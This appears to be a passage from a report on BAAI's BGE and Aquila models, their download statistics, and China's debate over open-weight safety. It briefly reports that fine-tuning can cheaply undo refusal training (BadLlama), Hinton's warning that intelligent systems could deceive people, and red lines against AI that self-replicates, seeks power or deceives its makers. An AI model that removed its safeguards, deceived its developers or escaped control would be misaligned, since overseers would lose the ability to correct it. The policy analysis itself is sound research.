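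BAAI can license its own work in selecting and pairing the texts, but the people who wrote the Zhihu answers and news articles keep whatever rights they have in them.

BAAI also published datasets for training language models. Its instruction datasets include Infinity Instruct and COIG, a Chinese collection that had 191,000 entries in its first phase. The Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI) series supplies Chinese web text for base models. IndustryCorpus contains text sorted by industry, which suits the specialist training that Lin compared to graduate school.

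The downloads BAAI reported in June 2024 suggest that these datasets reached far fewer people directly than the models did. But few people train models, and a single download can serve a whole team. Everyone who uses BGE also benefits from C-MTP without downloading it.

### What the download figures mean

Hugging Face displays a model's downloads over roughly the past month. The figures below for the embedding models come from BAAI's *BGE* page and date from early May 2026. The figure for the chat model dates from later that month.

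| Model | Parameters | Language | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-small-en-v1.5 | 33 million | English | 22.6 million |
| BGE-M3 | 568 million | More than 100 | 16.9 million |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.3 billion | English | 11.5 million |
| BGE-small-zh-v1.5 | 24 million | Chinese | 1.91 million |
| BGE-large-zh-v1.5 | 326 million | Chinese | 778,000 |
| AquilaChat2-34B | 34 billion | Chinese and English | 848 |

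BGE-M3 had about 20,000 times as many downloads as AquilaChat2-34B, and its count has grown quickly. *Embedding Models*, a list by the Hugging Face user grx96, showed 3.03 million downloads in December 2024. *Embedding*, by another user, Huggngfaecbro, showed 35.2 million by mid-July 2026. The *bge-m3* page from Mixpeek, a company that sells search software, listed 36.1 million in November.

The model had not changed for two years, so the number of users probably did not double in the eleven weeks between May and July. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for certain files counts as a download. For most models the counted file is a small settings file, and a request that only checks whether it has changed also counts. A server that restarts 50 times a day can therefore add 50 downloads without fetching the weights again.

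Automated software tests have the same effect. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests regularly downloaded an old model that hardly anyone used. The researchers count at most one download per user per day to reduce the distortion. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that automated downloads especially inflate the figures for small models, which favours BGE in any comparison with Aquila.

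The download counts leave out other use. A company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Hugging Face is also inaccessible in China, according to a community article on the site (Hugging Face, 2025), and many Chinese developers get models from ModelScope instead. That may explain why the English BGE models have many times the downloads of the Chinese ones, although *C-Pack* was mainly about Chinese. The figure of 848 therefore leaves out many of the people most likely to want Aquila.

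The gap in likes, which require a person to click a button, is much smaller. In January 2025, BGE-M3 had about 1,610 likes and BAAI's AquilaChat2-34B had 47, a ratio of 34 to one. People can like a model without using it, so likes are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the ratio of 20,000 to one is a poor measure of relative popularity.

There is better evidence that people use BGE-M3. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, reported on its *BAAI* (2025) page that BGE-M3 processed 10.2 billion tokens a week in June 2026. At the listed price of one cent per million tokens, that is worth only about 100 dollars a week, but people can use the model through other services or run it without paying. Microsoft has also featured BGE-M3 on its Foundry platform as a model that has stayed relevant while newer ones appeared.

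### Why BGE spread and Aquila did not

Size is the most obvious reason. BGE-M3 has a sixtieth of the parameters of AquilaChat2-34B and needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it runs on an ordinary gaming card. According to the Hugging Face article, models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 92 per cent of downloads among the 50 most downloaded developers.

An embedding model is also much harder to replace than a chat model. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a company that changes its embedding model must process all its documents again. This gives it a reason to keep a model that works well enough. Companies had good reasons to replace BAAI's Aquila2 chat models, which dated from 2023, because Alibaba kept releasing new generations of Qwen in many sizes. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen models accounted for 1 per cent of new adaptations of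 open language models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026.

BGE has strong competitors. In July 2026, Hugging Face listed 35.2 million monthly downloads for BGE-M3, compared with 10.8 million for Qwen's small embedding model and 254 million for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an older and much smaller model from another developer.

The licence probably made a smaller difference. Aquila's terms already allowed commercial use, but company lawyers had to read an unfamiliar agreement, whereas most already knew the MIT licence. Another obstacle was technical, since the standard way of loading AquilaChat2-34B requires users to run code that comes with the model, which is a security risk.

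BGE made BAAI more prominent abroad than its language models did. In October 2025 the Hugging Face article ranked BAAI eleventh among all developers by total downloads, one place above Alibaba and first among non-profits. Lambert and Brand, who exclude embedding models, leave BAAI off their list of Chinese developers.

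## Safety measures and the Chinese debate on open models

BAAI cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so most of its safety work had to come before release. It selected and filtered the training text, and had people test the finished model with provocative prompts. These steps mainly controlled what the model would tell ordinary users. They did much less to prevent deliberate misuse, which is the main concern in the wider debate over open weights.

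### Choosing and filtering the text

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In her June 2023 lecture, Lin said that little of it is Chinese, and that only 17 per cent of the sites that supplied the Chinese text are in mainland China. BAAI used Chinese text that it had collected itself since 2019. Li reported that more than 99 per cent of this text came from domestic sites. These sites must register with the state, which Lin argued made their content more trustworthy.

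Registration lets the authorities identify who runs a site, but it doesn't ensure that its content is accurate. Operators who can be traced have a strong reason to remove anything the authorities forbid. A model trained on such sites therefore learns mostly from text that has already been through Chinese censorship, and its training data includes little Chinese writing from outside the mainland.

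For Aquila2, BAAI kept only a few thousand trusted sources from its WuDaoCorpora collection, according to Zhang and colleagues. It then used hand-labelled examples to train a filter for four kinds of risky text: content about illegal activities, private personal data, harmful advice, and advertising. The filter removed about 3 per cent of the remaining text, though part of that was advertising, which concerns quality more than safety.

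Zhang and colleagues describe this choice of sources only for the Chinese text. Aquila2's English web text came largely from Falcon RefinedWeb, a dataset extracted from Common Crawl. This was consistent with Lin's objection, which concerned only the Chinese part of Common Crawl, but it meant that BAAI's most careful selection covered only part of the training data.

Filtering is harder to undo in an open-weight model than refusal training. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can reverse that with a little more training. If the dangerous material was never in the training data, an attacker has to find it and add it. Illegal activities and harmful advice could include instructions for hacking or making weapons, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether BAAI looked for such instructions.

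BAAI's last step was a red-team test, in which people from outside the project posed as hostile users. BAAI ran it only on the model that had done best in earlier rounds of testing. Such a test can catch a chatbot that insults people or breaks Chinese content rules. It is less informative about an open model, because an attacker can retrain the model before using it. Lin gave no results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the models failed.

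### Content control and dangerous misuse

Content control is meant to prevent insults, bias, false claims and, in China, statements that the authorities forbid. This is a different goal from guarding against misuse, which means preventing the model from giving an attacker real help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer can achieve either goal without achieving the other. For example, a model might avoid every forbidden political subject and still write malicious software.

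Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing consultancy, explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* that the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety, which concerns harm from accidents and misuse, and AI security, which concerns attacks on the system itself. The shared term makes the two easy to confuse. Concordia found that China's industry associations had set up several projects under this heading but focused mainly on content and data security.

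BAAI's published measures fit that pattern. The omission probably did little harm in 2023, when its language models were too weak to help a serious attacker much. The same checks would not be enough for a far more capable model.

### The data-compliance claim

BAAI advertised Aquila as the first open-source Chinese-English model that both allowed commercial use and met China's domestic data requirements. Compliance mattered to companies because those that build on a base model also take on any legal problems in its training data.

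China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) noted that BAAI had not published the pretraining data and that it was unclear which requirements BAAI meant. BAAI's description of the data listed ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories, and China Policy questioned whether these would satisfy the government's proposed rules on generative AI.

Those rules were still a draft when BAAI made the claim, so BAAI could not yet have complied with the final version. It may have meant China's existing laws on personal information and data security. Its preference for registered Chinese sites would help it comply with rules on content, but would not show that it had permission to use the text.

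Zhang and colleagues list the book section of RedPajama, an American dataset, among Aquila2's training data sources. RedPajama's publisher later withdrew that section after reports of copyright infringement. A company therefore could not safely treat "data compliance" as a guarantee, though this does not prove that BAAI broke Chinese law.

### The June 2023 safety forum

BAAI released Wu Dao 3.0 on the first day of its 2023 conference. On the second day, it held a forum on AI safety and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, the 2023 conference was BAAI's first with a full day of speeches on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

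Speaking by video, Altman called for common international standards and said that solving alignment would require the best minds from around the world, including China's. According to *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* (Zheng, 2023), he also said that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its safety work, but he named no model or date. OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025.

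Altman also asked researchers to share more of their safety findings. That is a much smaller step than publishing weights, because a lab can explain how it tests a model without letting anyone download it.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, spoke about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. He said researchers can examine every neuron and weight in an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain. This work requires access to the weights, so open models let many more people do it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was less hopeful. He warned that very intelligent systems would become good at deceiving people, and said he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one, Synced reported.

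### Huang's own view of the risks

In a 2015 article, Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a machine that surpassed the human brain. He was hopeful about the result but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views from that article onward. In 2021, he and six colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI, naming models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines that escape human control.

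Huang later said that AI was frightening because it "learns pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later, he put more emphasis on defence, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

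This view is easier to reconcile with open releases than support for a pause. If defenders can get the same models as attackers, they can use them to find and repair weaknesses. But this assumes that defenses can keep up with attacks. A company can repair software in days, but developing a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer.

Huang also called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. BAAI didn't invest equally in the two, and Logogram describes it as not having been a major producer of safety research. It did more to bring safety researchers together than to do safety research.

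### BAAI and the Beijing red lines

In October 2023, Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, joined Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories of the meeting's statement warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades and that people could easily bypass developers' current safety filters.

The scientists wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, "including open-source copies and derivatives", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also proposed red lines, or limits on what AI systems may do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

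Nobody can do that with a model whose weights are public, because nobody knows where all the copies are. The proposal therefore implies that developers should not publish any model that might cross a red line, although the signatories did not say so explicitly. They said that developers of the most advanced models should first satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross the lines. BAAI could support this and keep publishing Aquila and BGE, which were far less advanced.

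BAAI helped to organise the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its partner was the Safe AI Forum, a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI. The participants included Zhang, Huang, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials responded enthusiastically.

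The 24 signatories named five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. They called for governments to register large training runs and for over a third of AI research money to go to safety. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia, notes that Zhang Peng of the model developer Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, although neither had expressed much concern about such risks before. The statement was not binding, so their companies took on no specific duties.

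### The March 2024 panel

Later that month, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang discussed open models in Beijing with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI policy. Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

Zhang said that both open and closed models carry risks, but that people can verify and review open ones more easily. BAAI's own experience supports this view. *Skywork* measured the loss of Aquila2-34B and showed that the model behaved strangely on GSM8K. This test required the model's weights, and the supplier of a closed model decides who gets access to them.

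But developers cannot fix a fault in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. BAAI withdrew Aquila2's GSM8K score, but the existing copies stayed the same. This did little harm because only a test score was in question. If researchers discovered that a published model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be too late to recall the copies, and attackers might even learn from the discovery which model to download.

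Zhang's other proposal partly answers this objection. He said that every model should have to pass a safety certification before release, when the developer can still hold it back. For an open model, a certificate based only on the original model's refusals would be worth little, so the testers would also have to try to remove its safeguards, as attackers will. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than 200 dollars to undo the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and it kept its general abilities.

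Zhang also wanted AI developers to spend more on safety. He had heard at a private meeting that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety, and he suggested 10 or 15 per cent for AI because the technology might lead to human extinction. This was less than half the share he had asked for in the two statements he signed.

Xue thought governments should encourage open source in basic research and let companies compete with closed products. He said people who intend to do harm will always find a way, whether a model is open or closed. He compared AI to biotechnology, which people can also misuse, and concluded that society needs a system to prevent abuse and stop the abusers.

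Closing a model can make an attack harder for most people who want to do harm, because they have little expertise, time or money, although it will not stop a determined and skilled attacker. The supplier of a closed model can also watch for suspicious requests and cut off an account. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the authorities have to detect abuse some other way. The comparison with biotechnology is awkward for Xue because governments restrict who can obtain dangerous pathogens as well as punishing people who misuse them.

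His argument is much stronger for weak models. If a model adds almost nothing to what a search engine provides, restricting it hurts honest users a lot and hardly affects attackers. This was probably true of BAAI's releases. The disagreement is about how capable a model must be before this changes, and none of the three panellists proposed a threshold.

Li Hang treated openness as a business decision. He agreed with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, that the leading company will keep its model closed, as will a second-placed company that wants to catch up, while the third or fourth may publish a model to gain an advantage. This explains why a company's commitment to openness may not last, but it doesn't show whether openness is safe. It also applies only loosely to BAAI, which was not the leader but had no product to sell.

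### The quarrel between Baidu and 360

The best-known Chinese debate about open models in 2024 was commercial. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said it made no sense to open-source large language models and closed ones would increase their lead. In April, Zhou Hongyi of the cybersecurity company 360 called claims that open models were inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024).

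Li was concerned about how a company could recover the large sums it spends on training. Alibaba could do so if developers who use its free models also rent its computers. Customers also had reasons to prefer open models. A designer in Zhejiang found closed models too expensive and risky, and switched to Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which he judged equally accurate. A university team that built a chatbot for psychological support also chose open models after considering cost and the privacy of its users' data.

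Caixin placed BAAI on the open side of this dispute, but neither side based its case on whether open models were safe. The commercial and safety arguments may even conflict, because the closer open models come to the best closed ones, the more useful they are to both honest companies and attackers. Baidu reversed its policy in June 2025, as Li Hang's theory would predict, and published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models after cheap open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had weakened its position.

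### Chinese rules on open models

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, and contain no separate rules for open models. A company that put Aquila into a public chatbot was therefore responsible for the chatbot's output, but BAAI's responsibility as the publisher of the weights was less clear. Under a technical standard of February 2024, providers who build on another developer's base model should use one registered with the authorities. This discouraged Chinese companies from building public services on foreign open models.

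In March 2024, a group of legal scholars led by Zhang Linghan proposed a national AI law. Under Article 50, "critical" systems would include base models above an unspecified size or level of use. Their developers would have to register them and test them for safety every year. Article 77 would require developers of AGI to align it with human values and report regular safety reviews to the government. But Article 95 would exclude free, open-source models from the law, according to AI Safety in China.

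That exemption would protect universities and non-profits such as BAAI from costs they could hardly afford. Read literally, it would also let a developer avoid registration and testing by giving away a very powerful model. Zhang Hongjiang wanted certification for every released model, and the Oxford signatories had specifically included open copies in their registration plan. The scholars' draft had no official status, but it shows how much China's experts disagreed on this point.

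Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI safety had become a higher priority for the government by August 2024, though it was still linked to technological progress and competition between states. The next month, a national standards committee published its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee warned that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and that flaws in a base model can spread to the models built on it. It still recommended sharing AI technology under open-source terms and did not propose a limit on publishing weights.

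The government has continued to support open models since then, but its support for the most powerful ones looks less certain. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to a later issue of AI Safety in China. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it led a prominent ranking for web programming, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. In a speech the following day, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also warned about how fast AI is progressing, as The Wire China reported in *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* disputes the common view that the speech endorsed open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that the government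 will treat some open models more strictly than others. In August, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that people had predicted a crackdown since early 2025, yet Chinese companies were still publishing their weights.
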